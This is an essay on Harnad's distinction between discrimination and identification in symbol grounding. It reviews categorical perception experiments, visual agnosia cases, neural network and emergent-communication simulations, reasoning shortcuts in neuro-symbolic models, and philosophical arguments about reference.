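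*Moving away from deficiency models*, an article on how bilinguals categorise speech, describes an experiment that avoids this difficulty because listeners don't have to remember one sound while waiting for another. They heard words ranging from "beach" to "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. The words differed in voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vibration in the vocal cords. Before clicking, listeners looked at the peach more when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was zero, even on trials where they then clicked on the beach. They were therefore sensitive to a difference between sounds they gave the same name.

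These studies are about speech, and applying them to Harnad's distinction is an inference. Because of them, speech no longer looks like a clear case of comparison that depends entirely on naming. They also make speech a weaker example of the gaps that categorical perception might create between categories. They do not settle whether such gaps exist elsewhere. Harnad's own example in 1990 was colour, where he regards the main boundaries as inborn.

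### Whether learning a name changes a comparison

An experimenter cannot tell whether learning to name created people's category boundaries if they had those boundaries before the experiment. Harnad and his colleagues therefore taught people new categories and tested how well they could tell items apart before and after the training. Harnad summarises a 1997 experiment with Pevtzow in which people learned to sort visual textures. After a hard sorting task, they were significantly less accurate at discriminating textures from the same category. They were more accurate at discriminating textures from different categories, but this improvement fell just short of statistical significance. An easy sorting task produced no significant change.

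In *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) used black-and-white textures from two categories with invented names, "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". No single detail gave the category away. Each texture consisted of hundreds of tiny squares, and the patterns on most of these squares depended on the category while the rest varied at random. In the second of two experiments, 41 people first rated how different the two textures in each of 40 pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In half of the pairs, both textures came from the same category, although the participants did not yet know that there were categories. They then made 400 attempts to sort single textures, with immediate correction, and finally rated the same pairs again.

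The researchers counted people as learners if they reached 80% accuracy and stayed there. Among the 18 who learned during training, the average rating for pairs from different categories rose by 1.8 points. Their average rating for pairs from the same category fell by 0.43, which was not significant. The 15 who failed to learn had as many trials and as much correction as the learners, but neither rating changed significantly. Across all participants, those who sorted more accurately also showed a larger change in the expected direction.

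The comparison between learners and non-learners is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because participants' own success determined their group. The groups already differed before training. Future learners rated pairs from different categories 5.04 on average and pairs from the same category 4.01, while non-learners' averages were 4.87 and 4.55. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues suggest that some participants had begun to learn the relevant features just by looking at the textures during the first round of ratings. If so, the influence ran in both directions, because comparing the textures also helped people learn their names.

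Ratings can also be affected by names. Someone who knows that one texture is a Kalamite and the other a Lakamite may rate them as more different because their names differ, even if they look no more different than before. The researchers tried to rule out this "naming bias" by recording electrical activity from the scalp. An early response at the back of the head, about 150 to 220 milliseconds after a texture appeared, became smaller in learners. Its size after learning correlated with how much more different the two categories had come to seem. A later response, which researchers usually associate with decisions, showed no such correlation. This makes a purely verbal explanation less likely. However, the correlation comes from only 18 people, and the recordings were made while they sorted the textures, not while they compared them.

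A test with right and wrong answers is harder to bias than a rating. Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Newly learned categories induce pre-attentive categorical perception of faces*, taught people new categories of faces and then gave them an ABX task. Participants were more accurate when the two faces came from different categories than when both came from the same one. But they could have remembered the category names of A and B and matched them to that of X, a shortcut that may also explain the speech results.

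According to Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues, Jonathan Folstein and his colleagues trained people to categorise cars, then showed them two cars in succession and asked only whether both had appeared in the same place. Names were no help in this task. Visual areas of the brain responded differently when the cars differed in a way that mattered for the learned categories. This is evidence that the training affected visual processing, although the task did not measure how well people could tell the cars apart.

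*Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain* reports that people who learned to classify skin lesions came to see the similarities between lesions differently. The paper attributes the change mainly to the categories in the world and the structure of the task, not to labels in the learner's head. On this view, the learner becomes more sensitive to features that help her answer correctly, whether she answers with a word or by pressing a button. This fits Harnad's broad definition of a name as any distinctive response to a class of things.

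Training also affects some people more than others. In *Discrimination sensitivity of visual shapes sharpens in autistic adults*, explicit training increased autistic adults' sensitivity at the boundary between two categories of shapes. Non-autistic adults already showed heightened sensitivity there before training, and it did not increase afterwards. Because a boundary effect may exist before a naming lesson, experiments need to measure sensitivity beforehand to show that the lesson caused it.

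Learning to identify things probably changes how people compare them, at least when the categories are hard to learn. If so, the bold reading of independence is false. Harnad can accept this, since he already allowed for learned boundary effects in 1990, but it complicates his account of discrimination. If an icon depends only on the input, training cannot alter it, so a trained person's comparisons must draw on something besides icons. In 2005 Harnad described learned categorical perception as working like "a kind of input filter" that enhances some features and suppresses others. He had introduced the filter to explain naming, but the experiments suggest that people also use it when they judge how different two things look.

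### Patients who can copy what they cannot recognise

Brain damage may show whether discrimination or identification can survive without the other. Visual agnosia is a failure to recognise things by sight that isn't due to poor eyesight, general intellectual decline or trouble finding words. In 1890 the German neurologist Heinrich Lissauer distinguished two forms of it. People with apperceptive agnosia have trouble perceiving shapes and cannot copy or match them. People with associative agnosia can often copy and match drawings without knowing what they show.

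In *Associative Visual Agnosia* (1971), Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described a physician who could not name common objects by sight. When he saw a stethoscope, he described a long cord with a round thing at the end and asked whether it could be a watch. He could recognise objects by touch, so he had not lost his knowledge of them. He also copied line drawings, including a train and a pig, reproducing the differences between them well enough that the copies were recognisable, but he could not identify what they showed.

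Harnad's 1990 paper does not mention agnosia, so the connection to his claim is an inference, but on the face of it agnosia fits the claim very well. In an influential description, Hans-Lukas Teuber called agnosia a normal percept that has lost its meaning. If he was right, these patients have what they need to compare things and lack only what they need to identify them.

Later researchers doubted that the percept was normal. In *A Case of Integrative Visual Agnosia* (1987), Jane Riddoch and Glyn Humphreys described a man known as H.J.A., who lost the ability to recognise most objects by sight after a stroke. He could accurately copy an etching of St Paul's Cathedral, but it took him hours of working line by line. He had trouble with overlapping drawings, and he recognised silhouettes better than line drawings, although line drawings contain more information. Riddoch and Humphreys concluded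 that he could see the details but had difficulty combining them into a whole. In *Visual Agnosia* (1990), Martha Farah argued more generally that associative agnosia involves impaired perception. A patient can make a good copy by reproducing each small part without seeing the object as a whole, so a good copy does not prove that perception is normal.

Harnad's definition of discrimination does not require comparing things quickly or seeing each object as a whole, so a patient who matches drawings detail by detail still discriminates them. The modest reading of independence therefore holds even if Farah is right. But the cases would no longer show that the damage spared everything needed for comparison and destroyed only a separate mechanism for identification. Damage to one shared stage of vision could make both tasks harder, and a patient might still manage matching because it can be done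 piece by piece.

Neuropsychologists usually try to rule out this kind of explanation by looking for patients with the opposite pattern, in this case people who can identify objects by sight but cannot compare them. Harnad's theory gives little reason to expect such patients, because his filter works on icons and damage that destroyed the icons should disrupt both abilities.

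## Simulated networks and agents that learn to compare and to name

Experiments on people suggest that learning to name things can change how alike they look, but psychologists have to infer this from ratings, mistakes and electrical recordings. In an artificial neural network, researchers can directly measure the activity that each input produces and calculate how far apart any two inputs are. Harnad and two colleagues did this in the early 1990s, using networks small enough for them to see why the change occurs.

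### Networks that copy lines and then sort them

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, gave their networks eight "lines" of increasing length. Each line was a row of eight numbers, one for each input unit, and the researchers tried six codes. In the "thermometer" code, line 4 is 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, so lines 4 and 5 differ in one position and lines 1 and 8 differ in seven. In the "place" code, line 4 is 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, and any two lines differ in exactly two positions. The thermometer code is more like one of Harnad's icons because it preserves how similar the lengths are. The other four codes were variants of these two that let activity spread to neighbouring units or suppressed it there.

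The experiment had four steps:

1. A network learned to reproduce each line at its output. Between input and output it had a layer of "hidden" units, typically three or four.
2. The researchers recorded the activity of the hidden units for every line and calculated the distance between each pair of lines. With four hidden units, if line X produces activities x₁ to x₄ and line Y produces y₁ to y₄, the distance is √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)² + (x₄ − y₄)²).
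3. They added one output unit. The network continued to reproduce the lines, but it also learned to signal "short" for lines 1 to 4 and "long" for lines 5 to 8.
4. They measured all the distances again.

After the copying stage, networks with the plain place code had equal distances between all pairs of lines. With the thermometer codes, the distance grew with the difference in length, as it does in people's judgements. Learning to sort then reduced the distances between lines with the same name and increased those between lines with different names. This happened with all six codes and is the same pattern as categorical perception in people.

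Harnad and colleagues traced the effect to how such networks learn. As a network learns to copy the eight lines, their hidden patterns move as far apart as they can while each unit's activity stays between 0 and 1. To sort the lines, the network needs a flat boundary between the "short" patterns and the "long" ones. Training moves the patterns until such a boundary exists, pushing hardest on those closest to the boundary. Patterns that have already spread to the edges of the available space can form two groups only if some of them move closer together.

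The effect persisted with twelve hidden units, so it did not depend on squeezing the lines through only a few. A smaller version was present as soon as a network could sort the lines, so it did not depend on excessive training either. The effect was much weaker, and absent for some codes, when the researchers compared networks that had only copied the lines with separate networks that had also learned to sort them. Harnad and colleagues considered the comparison within a single network more natural, since the same person both compares and names. Even so, part of what they measured depends on the state of a particular network after the copying stage.

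Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) followed up with twelve lines and three categories in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, and got much the same result. They also taught some networks the names of only the shortest and longest lines in each category. A network with a blurred thermometer code then sorted the lines in between correctly, but one with the plain place code did not. This supports Harnad's view that names build on icons, because the names extended to new lines only when the input preserved those lines' likeness to the ones already taught.

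The researchers took the distance between hidden patterns as a measure of how well a network could discriminate the lines. They did not test discrimination directly, since no network had an output indicating whether two lines were the same. The design does suggest that the loss of distance within a category was limited, because the sorting networks also had to keep reproducing each line, which they could not do if two different short lines had produced identical hidden patterns.

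### When learning a name changes little

An easy sorting task did not significantly change how well people discriminated textures, and networks show a similar limit. *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) reports that Tijsseling and Harnad repeated the line experiments in *Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by BackProp Nets* and found that the effect does not occur when the categories are already far apart after copying, or when they are so entangled that the network cannot separate them.

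Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, used categories whose difficulty they could adjust. Each input was a list of N features with the value 1 or −1. The two categories, A and B, always had opposite values on k of the features, and the remaining N − k were random. If N is 20 and k is 16, two members of the same category differ on average in 2 features and two members of different categories in 18. If k is only 2, the averages are 9 and 11, so the categories are much harder to tell apart.

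A network first learned to restore examples from corrupted copies, without any information about categories. This stage represented becoming familiar with things by looking at them. The network then learned the category names from corrections until it was right 99% of the time. After each stage, the researchers measured the average distances between hidden-layer patterns within and between categories, then subtracted the earlier averages from the later ones.

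When k was large, learning the names changed these distances very little. Copying favours whatever varies most across the examples, and with a large k that is the difference between the categories, so the network had largely separated them before it was given any names. As k fell, copying separated the categories less well, and more of the separation had to come from sorting, which gave weight to the k relevant features and suppressed the others. At the lowest values of k, the categories contracted strongly but moved apart less. Thériault and colleagues attribute this to the suppression of so many features, which shrinks all distances, and they do not claim that the same happens in people.

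They illustrate the prediction with someone who has never seen cats or cars. After looking at hundreds of pictures of both, she only needs to be told which is called which, and the names should not change how the pictures look to her. The model therefore explains why categorical perception appears in some experiments but not others. But it offers no way to calculate k for a real texture or a real chick, and people may find one feature much more noticeable than another. Without an independent measure of difficulty, the model could be made to fit almost any human result.

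### Names learned from other names

Harnad also needed names to combine, so that a system that can name horses and stripes could recognise a zebra from a description. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000), tested this with images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions. Their network had an artificial retina of 49 units, six further units for names, and five hidden units that received input from both. It learned in three stages and then took a test:

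1. The network saw a shape and learned to produce the largest example of that shape as its output.
2. It learned to produce the shape's name as well.
3. With the retina switched off, it received pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and learned to produce both.
4. In the test, it saw only the shapes, and the researchers checked whether it called them symmetric or asymmetric.

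The ten networks were right 92% of the time, although none had ever received the word "symmetric" together with a picture. Control networks that skipped the second stage were right 63% of the time. The researchers put chance at 50% and think the controls beat it because the first stage had already partly separated the new categories. After that stage, the hidden patterns for circles were closer to those for squares than to those for ellipses or rectangles.

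Most of the change in the hidden patterns also came before the network had any names. The average distance between the centres of the four categories rose from 0.15 to 1.14 in the first stage and only to 1.16 in the second, when the network learned names. In their 2002 chapter, Cangelosi and colleagues write that identification does not require naming, because a system can react consistently to a class of things without a label for it. By that standard, the first stage already involved identification. The distances fit the view that learning to sort changes people's perception, whether or not they learn a word.

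In a second simulation, networks learned the names "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures. They then learned from names alone that "horse" and "stripes" go with "zebra", and that "turtle" and "spots" go with an invented animal, the "sportoise". Eight of the ten networks, but none of the controls, then named both animals correctly in at least half of the pictures. Cangelosi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 7% for the controls, which seems inconsistent with their own results for each network. Six of the ten controls named more than half of the zebras correctly, and a seventh named every sportoise correctly.

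The simulation shows that a name can be connected to pictures through other names, but it avoids two difficulties in Harnad's argument. A filter that correctly identifies horses should exclude zebras, but this was not a problem in the simulation because its zebra picture was a picture of a horse with stripes. The networks also had no word or operation for "and". They received several names at once and learned to produce them together, and the researchers interpreted the result as a statement. In Harnad's terms, such a network has acquired more names but has not yet combined them into anything that could be true or false.

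Cangelosi and colleagues also describe a simulation of a mushroom world, in which a population of networks forages for food. All the foragers learn by trial and error to eat mushrooms with one feature and to mark the location of those with another. They must also learn to return to mushrooms that have both features, which "toilers" learn from the features themselves and "thieves" learn from hearing other foragers call out "eat" and "mark". Thieves correctly returned to 55 mushrooms and toilers to 44, and when the two competed to reproduce, thieves made up the whole population in fewer than ten generations. When mushrooms were scarce and calling out could mean losing one to a thief, toilers outcompeted thieves and the foragers stopped calling out.

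The thieves' advantage probably comes partly from the simulation's design. Toilers had to learn to ignore three irrelevant features, whereas thieves received only the calls, which contain no irrelevant information. The simulation supports the claim that hearsay can save effort more strongly than the claim that the thieves could recognise the right mushrooms for themselves.

### How far small networks support the proposal

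Together, these simulations show that a simple learning procedure can produce several effects that Harnad's theory requires. A network can learn to name things by changing how similar its internal representations of them are, and it can connect a new name to pictures through names it has already learned. The simulations do not show that people learn this way. Nor do they show that the procedure would work for a full human vocabulary, which Harnad listed in 1992 among the questions his line networks left open. Feature learning has since gone far beyond eight lines, but this does not show that names learned from descriptions would transfer equally well on a large scale.

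It is harder to say whether the names mean anything to the networks. Replying to Christiansen and Chater, Harnad agreed that a correlation between a network's internal states and symbolic inputs does not ground anything, because the inputs need an interpreter. He called his own line networks "isolated toy nets". The row 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 stands for a line only because the researchers decided it does, so by his own standard the names "short" and "long" were not grounded in lines. The artificial retina is an improvement, because its activity depends on the pattern of points in an image. But a network that sorts shapes is little more than a feature detector, and Harnad considered it a mistake to attribute meaning to any feature detector on its own.

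### Steels's discrimination and naming games

In all these simulations except part of the mushroom world, the researchers supplied the correct names. Luc Steels, a Belgian researcher in artificial intelligence, wanted agents to develop both their categories and their names without a teacher who already had them. He used two kinds of repeated interaction, which he called games. An agent plays the discrimination game alone:

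1. The agent perceives several objects, one of which is the topic.
2. It measures each object on a few scales, such as size and brightness.
3. It searches its existing categories, each of which covers a range on one scale, for a category or combination that fits the topic and none of the other objects.
4. If it finds one, the game succeeds. If it does not, the agent creates finer categories, for example by splitting a range in half, and these are available in later games.

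Suppose the topic has a brightness of 0.8 and the two other objects 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that distinguishes only "dark" (below 0.5) from "bright" will fail to single out the topic, because two of the objects are bright. If it splits "bright" at 0.75, it can succeed, because only the topic is above that value.

The naming game needs two agents, a speaker and a hearer, who perceive the same objects:

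1. The speaker chooses a topic and says the word it associates most strongly with it, or invents a word if it has none.
2. The hearer picks the object that the word suggests.
3. If the choice is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and its meaning and weaken competing links.
4. If the choice is wrong, or the hearer does not know the word, the speaker indicates the topic and the hearer learns the word for it.

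After many games between changing partners, a population can settle on shared words that nobody chose in advance. The naming game alone does not ground these words. Cangelosi and colleagues object that some models of this kind, including an early one by Steels, give agents a ready-made list of meanings, so the agents only have to match one set of symbols to another. The objection does not apply when the meanings come from discrimination games. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) cites a case study in which simulated agents developed both colour categories and labels for them by combining discrimination and naming games. In the Talking Heads experiment by Steels and Frédéric Kaplan, robotic agents described coloured shapes on a whiteboard.

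Steels's "discrimination" requires more than Harnad's, because the agent has to find a category that singles out the topic, not just judge how different two inputs are. But it requires less than identification, because the category has to exclude only the other objects present. "The bright one" is enough to pick out a lamp beside a shoe, but not lamps in general. Categories that are useful in many settings may come closer to ordinary concepts, but that depends on how varied the designer makes the settings.

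### Agents that succeed without shared concepts

More recent agents are neural networks that learn from photographs. Reward for successful communication shapes their symbols and some or all of their internal representations. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and her colleagues devised an influential referential game for two networks, the Sender and the Receiver. Both get two pictures of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The Sender knows which picture is the target and chooses one symbol from a fixed list. The Receiver sees the pictures in random order, along with the symbol, and has to choose the target. If it chooses correctly, both networks get a reward. One would naturally hope that the symbols will come to mean things like "beaver".

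Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the experiment with photographs of 463 kinds of thing and a list of 100 symbols. A network already trained to classify photographs turned each one into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents received as input. The researchers then compared this input, the Sender's representations and the Receiver's representations. Within each set, they calculated how similar every picture was to every other, and then correlated these similarities between sets. A score of 1 would mean that two sets ranked all pairs of pictures in the same order.

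After successful training, the Sender's and Receiver's similarities between pictures correlated with each other at 0.98, but each agent's correlated with those of the input at only 0.33. Training had brought the agents' similarities closer together while moving them away from the input's. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the Sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

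Pictures of the same kind of thing became less alike for Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, so this is not categorical perception. In Harnad's line networks, things with the same name moved closer together, and Bouchacourt and Baroni had considered that the agents might similarly lose the differences between one dog and another. But the line networks were corrected for every wrong name, while the agents only had to tell two pictures apart and didn't need to use one symbol for all beavers.

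In a harder version of the game, also designed by Lazaridou and her colleagues, the agents see different pictures of the same two kinds of thing, so the Receiver might have to find a beaver that the Sender has never seen. Only 19 of 100 training runs reached the researchers' threshold for success, compared with 96 in the original game. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the best agents from each version on both games, and then on pairs of random noise vectors in place of the photographs. Guessing would give 50% correct answers:

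| Agents trained with | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents communicated very well about noise, which contained no beavers or bayonets, so they must have been able to use properties of the input unrelated to the kinds of things in the photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not learned any conceptual properties, but that seems too strong for the agents trained with different pictures. Those agents succeeded 83% of the time, so they must have used something that two photographs of the same kind of thing tend to share, although it could be a typical background rather than the animal.

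The researchers also switched which vector was the target in 1,000 pairs of noise vectors. The Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of them, which they took as a sign that it was comparing the two inputs instead of describing the target. The switch alone doesn't establish this, because a Sender with a fixed name for each input would usually change its symbol too when the target changed. Keeping the target and replacing the other input would be more informative. A Sender with a fixed name for the target should then keep using it, but one whose symbol meant something like "the brighter one" might change symbols.

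Later experiments tried to make such strategies less useful. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) addresses the worry that symbols might work like hashes, codes that distinguish files without describing what is in them. Its experiments added noise to the Sender's picture or rotated it, left the Receiver's unchanged, and sometimes also had the agents guess the rotation. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) used a game in which the Receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures. Simply comparing two pictures is not enough to find the target among so many, but a sufficiently detailed hash could still solve the task.

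### Games about whole classes

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed what the agents had to communicate. In their "concept game", a teacher network receives several examples of a concept, such as red triangles, mixed with non-examples. It sends a short message to a student network, which must pick out the examples from a different set of pictures. The task is close to identification in Harnad's sense, because the message has to apply to red triangles the teacher did not receive but not to red circles or blue triangles.

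With simple coloured shapes, student networks were right 97% of the time on concepts used in training when they played an ordinary reference game, and 88% of the time when they played the concept game. In the concept game, they were right 75% of the time on new concepts. But messages in the concept game matched the concepts much better. On Mu and Goodman's score, where 0 means messages match concepts no better than chance and 1 means they match perfectly, the reference game scored 0.04 and the concept game scored 0.66. For red triangles, teachers in the concept game mostly used one message, while teachers in the reference game used many.

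An intermediate game, in which both agents saw the same set of examples, also made the messages more consistent, with a score of 0.59. Having to refer to several things at once therefore helped the agents develop more general messages, even when they saw the same pictures. Agents trained on sets could also refer to single objects, but agents trained on single objects transferred poorly to sets. Evidently, an agent can learn to pick out one object in front of it without learning a name for the object's class, much as Harnad argued about comparing icons.

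The results were less clear for photographs of birds. In the concept game, students sorted birds of familiar species with 88% accuracy, but the match between messages and species scored only 0.26. The low score could mean that teachers used several messages for one species, which would be harmless, or that one message covered several species that the students rarely had to tell apart. The accuracy figure does not distinguish these cases. In the second case, the agents would be sorting most of the birds correctly using categories other than the species the researchers had in mind.

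## What identifying the intended concept adds to Harnad's definition

The agents that Mu and Goodman trained on photographs of birds may have sorted most of the birds correctly by categories other than species. Whether such agents "identified" the birds depends on the definition of the word. Harnad required one name for each class of things. Many researchers who study trained models also require the name to stand for the class a designer intended, and some attribute this further requirement to Harnad.

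### Two definitions under one name

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, first posted in October 2025 and revised in August 2026. In these models, a neural network extracts concepts from an input, and explicit rules derive the answer from them. A reasoning shortcut is an assignment of concepts that gives correct answers under the rules but is not the intended one. Marconato and colleagues credit Harnad with the view that a system discriminates when it assigns different symbols to inputs representing different concepts, such as horses and cats. In their summary, identification also requires the symbols to be "exactly the concepts we have in mind".

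Neither definition matches Harnad's 1990 paper. His discrimination involves no symbols, and identification requires a name that is "usually arbitrary". He does not mention a designer or an intended concept when defining either term. He does use the phrase "intended interpretation" in a footnote, where he reports mathematicians' point that manipulating symbols cannot by itself capture what people intend them to mean. That is part of the grounding problem and adds no condition on naming.

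Both terms have therefore changed meaning. The newer "discrimination" is closer to Harnad's identification than to his discrimination, but it still differs from identification. A network that gave every photograph its own symbol would discriminate in the newer sense, because it would never use one symbol for both a horse and a mule. It would not identify horses in Harnad's sense, because it would have no single name for them.

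A network that always answers "mule" to a horse and "horse" to a mule, but makes no other mistakes, satisfies Harnad's definition of identification but not the stricter one. It gives each class a single name that it doesn't use for the other, which is enough for Harnad because names may be arbitrary. The stricter definition also requires the name to stand for what the designer intended, and the designer meant "horse" to stand for horses.

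| How a network names horses and mules | Different concepts get different symbols | Each class has one name (Harnad's identification) | Each name stands for the intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new symbol for every photograph | Yes | No | No |
| "Horse" for both | No | No | No |
| "Mule" for horses, "horse" for mules | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Horse" for horses, "mule" for mules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

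Harnad probably took the usual word for granted, since his own illustration has people calling a horse "a horse" and his proposed network receives icons together with feedback about their names. A trainer who speaks English would correct the swap as soon as the first horse appeared. Neuro-symbolic models usually get no such correction, because their training examples contain the final answer but not the concepts. Suppose a model controls a stable gate by the rule "open the gate if the animal is a horse or a mule", and the trainer corrects it only when the gate does the wrong thing. Swapping the two names then never causes an error. Harnad could leave the choice of name to the teacher, but when nobody teaches the names, designers have to state separately that the model must use the usual ones.

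Marconato and colleagues say that people who build these models easily overlook the problem because, in ordinary logic programming, they can count on a symbol's name to match its meaning. A programmer writing rules for adding two digits might set aside ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A trained model could swap the two sets and still get every sum right. Harnad warned in 1990 that programmers project the meanings in their own heads onto their programs. He suggested using Chinese code to train both computers and the apes in language experiments, which would make their performance harder to over-interpret.

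By Harnad's standard, the swapped network is as grounded as a correct one, because its symbol "mule" is connected to horses whether or not anyone interprets it. The stricter definition also requires the symbol to be connected to the concept an interpreter had in mind. The two standards are compatible, since the first concerns what connects a symbol to anything at all and the second concerns whether it is connected to the intended concept. But a network's failure to learn the intended concept is not evidence that its symbols are ungrounded.

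The swap causes harm when someone adds new rules that use the names. If the stable's owner adds a rule that keeps mules out of the breeding shed, the model will keep out the horses instead. Marconato and colleagues make the same point with a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights.

### What the behavioural test detects

Harnad's behavioural test seems to require more than his definition of identification, because the test covers everything a system's symbols refer to. Whether the swapped network passes depends on what its "mule" refers to. Harnad proposes the test as a check on an interpretation, so an examiner must first say what the symbols are supposed to mean and then see whether the system's behaviour fits. The network's behaviour stops fitting the English interpretation when it is shown its first horse, but it fits an interpretation in which the two words are exchanged.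 The test can therefore reveal the swap, but the swap is not a fault under the test.

Requiring descriptions makes a swap harder to sustain. Suppose a system with the swapped names has also learned from English texts that mules are nearly always sterile. When it sees a mare with her foal, it will report a mule with a foal, which conflicts with its description of mules. It could remove the conflict by also swapping the words in its descriptions, so that it says horses are nearly always sterile. Its "mule" would then mean *horse*, and only its vocabulary would differ from ours.

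In the Total Turing Test, people would notice even that difference, because the system would have to respond to descriptions as well as produce them. For example, a farmer who asked for the mule would get a horse. Harnad's full test therefore comes close to requiring the intended concepts, provided the examiners and designers speak the same language and the examiners try the relevant cases.

A small model does not face such a test. Harnad wrote in 2005 that all our categories are ways of behaving differently towards different kinds of things. The stable gate behaves the same way towards horses and mules, so watching it cannot show whether or how the network distinguishes them. Someone has to examine the concept values the network passes to the rules and compare them with the animals.

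### Discrimination between concepts, and identifiability

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use "discrimination" for a property of a set of rules. Rules have this property if exchanging two concepts in any assignment that satisfies the rules always produces one that breaks them. The stable-gate rule lacks this property because it treats horses and mules alike. The swapped network can therefore tell horses from mules even though the rule used to train it does not "discriminate" between them.

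Takemura and colleagues prove that if each symbol must go with exactly one concept, rules need this property to determine the intended assignment. They also give a counterexample showing that the property is not sufficient. Three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output after the first must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The intended values are 0, 1, 2. These rules have the property, since exchanging any two of the intended values breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy all the rules.

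Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, uses "discrimination" in yet another sense, to mean the ability to distinguish between easily confused concepts such as *zebra* and *horse*. She lists it among thirteen things that concepts make possible, separately from "similarity", which covers judgements of likeness. Her formal version of discrimination takes one input and two candidate concepts, whereas Harnad's takes two inputs and no concepts. Harnad treats withholding the name "horse" from a mule as part of identification, but it is closer to what Shani calls discrimination. She credits Harnad only with grounding, which she defines as connecting a concept to something outside the conceptual system.

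The term "identifiability" comes from statistics. A quantity in a statistical model is identifiable if different values of it would produce different patterns of data, so that unlimited data could determine its value. For example, if a scale records only the combined weight of two parcels, no number of readings will determine the weight of each. Marconato and colleagues apply the idea to neuro-symbolic models by asking whether the intended concept extractor is the only one that fits the labels as well as possible.

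Identifiability in this sense is a property of a task, including its rules, its data and the range of networks that could be trained on it, while Harnad's identification is an ability of a particular system. A network may happen to learn the intended concepts even when the task also permits others, and a badly trained network may miss them even when they are the only ones the task permits.

Independent component analysis is a statistical method for separating mixed signals, such as recordings of several people talking at once, into their sources. It can usually recover the voices but not their order, and its users accept this ambiguity because it rarely matters which voice comes first. They have in effect achieved Harnad's identification, with one arbitrary label for each speaker. A neuro-symbolic model needs more than arbitrary labels, because its rules refer to concepts by name, and exchanging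 two names can change what the rules do.

### Whether anything fixes the intended concept

The stricter definition assumes that the designer has a definite concept in mind. Philosophers of language have long argued about what could make a word stand for one thing and not another. Three of the problems they have raised apply to trained networks, each in a different way.

Christiansen and Chater used their example of people and shadows to raise Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem against Harnad. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may call it a horse, and a theory of meaning has to explain why this is a mistake. Fodor's solution was that cows cause people to say "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows never did. This is hard to apply to a network that responds to a four-legged outline, because horses and dimly lit cows trigger it in the same way, and neither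 connection obviously depends on the other. The designer can exclude the cows by adding night-time photographs of them labelled "not a horse", but this method deals only with the alternatives the designer thinks of.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language who sees a rabbit run past and hears a speaker say "gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at one means pointing at all of them, so more photographs would not settle the translation. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate the word for "same", and Quine argued that a different translation of that word could compensate for a different translation of "gavagai".

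Quine's problem is less serious for someone training a network than for a theory of meaning. In the framework of Marconato and colleagues, an extractor assigns concept values to inputs, and two extractors that assign the same values to all inputs are equivalent. Under this framework, a network that responds to undetached rabbit parts whenever a rabbit is present has therefore learned the intended concept. The difference between rabbits and their parts would matter if the rules involved counting, because a field with three rabbits contains many more than three rabbit parts.

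Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), concerns a whole language. It works as follows:

1. Pair off the objects in the world in any way.
2. Let each name refer to the partner of the object it usually refers to.
3. Let each predicate apply to the partners of the things it usually applies to.

Suppose Bess is a sleeping horse and Jack is a mule who is awake, and we reinterpret the words by swapping the two animals. "Bess" now refers to Jack, "Jack" refers to Bess, and "horse" and "asleep" apply to Jack instead of Bess. "Bess is a horse" and "Bess is asleep" remain true, and "Jack is a horse" remains false. If we reinterpret every word in this way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so the truth of what people say cannot show which interpretation is correct.

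This is a problem for Harnad's suspicion that rich symbol systems resist reinterpretation. His examples swapped the meanings of logical words, but Putnam keeps those meanings fixed and shows how the meanings of all the names and predicates can change together. If a system consists only of symbols and the sentences they form, Harnad's suspicion looks mistaken.

A grounded system has more than sentences. Harnad's robot produces "horse" in front of Bess and not in front of Jack, so the exchanged interpretation does not fit its behaviour. Putnam anticipated this kind of answer and replied that a theory of causal connections is only more sentences, which one can reinterpret like the others. David Lewis responded in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that words must refer to what they are causally connected with, and that this is a different requirement from making a sentence about causes true. Harnad can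 give the same reply, since his filter works whether or not anyone describes it.

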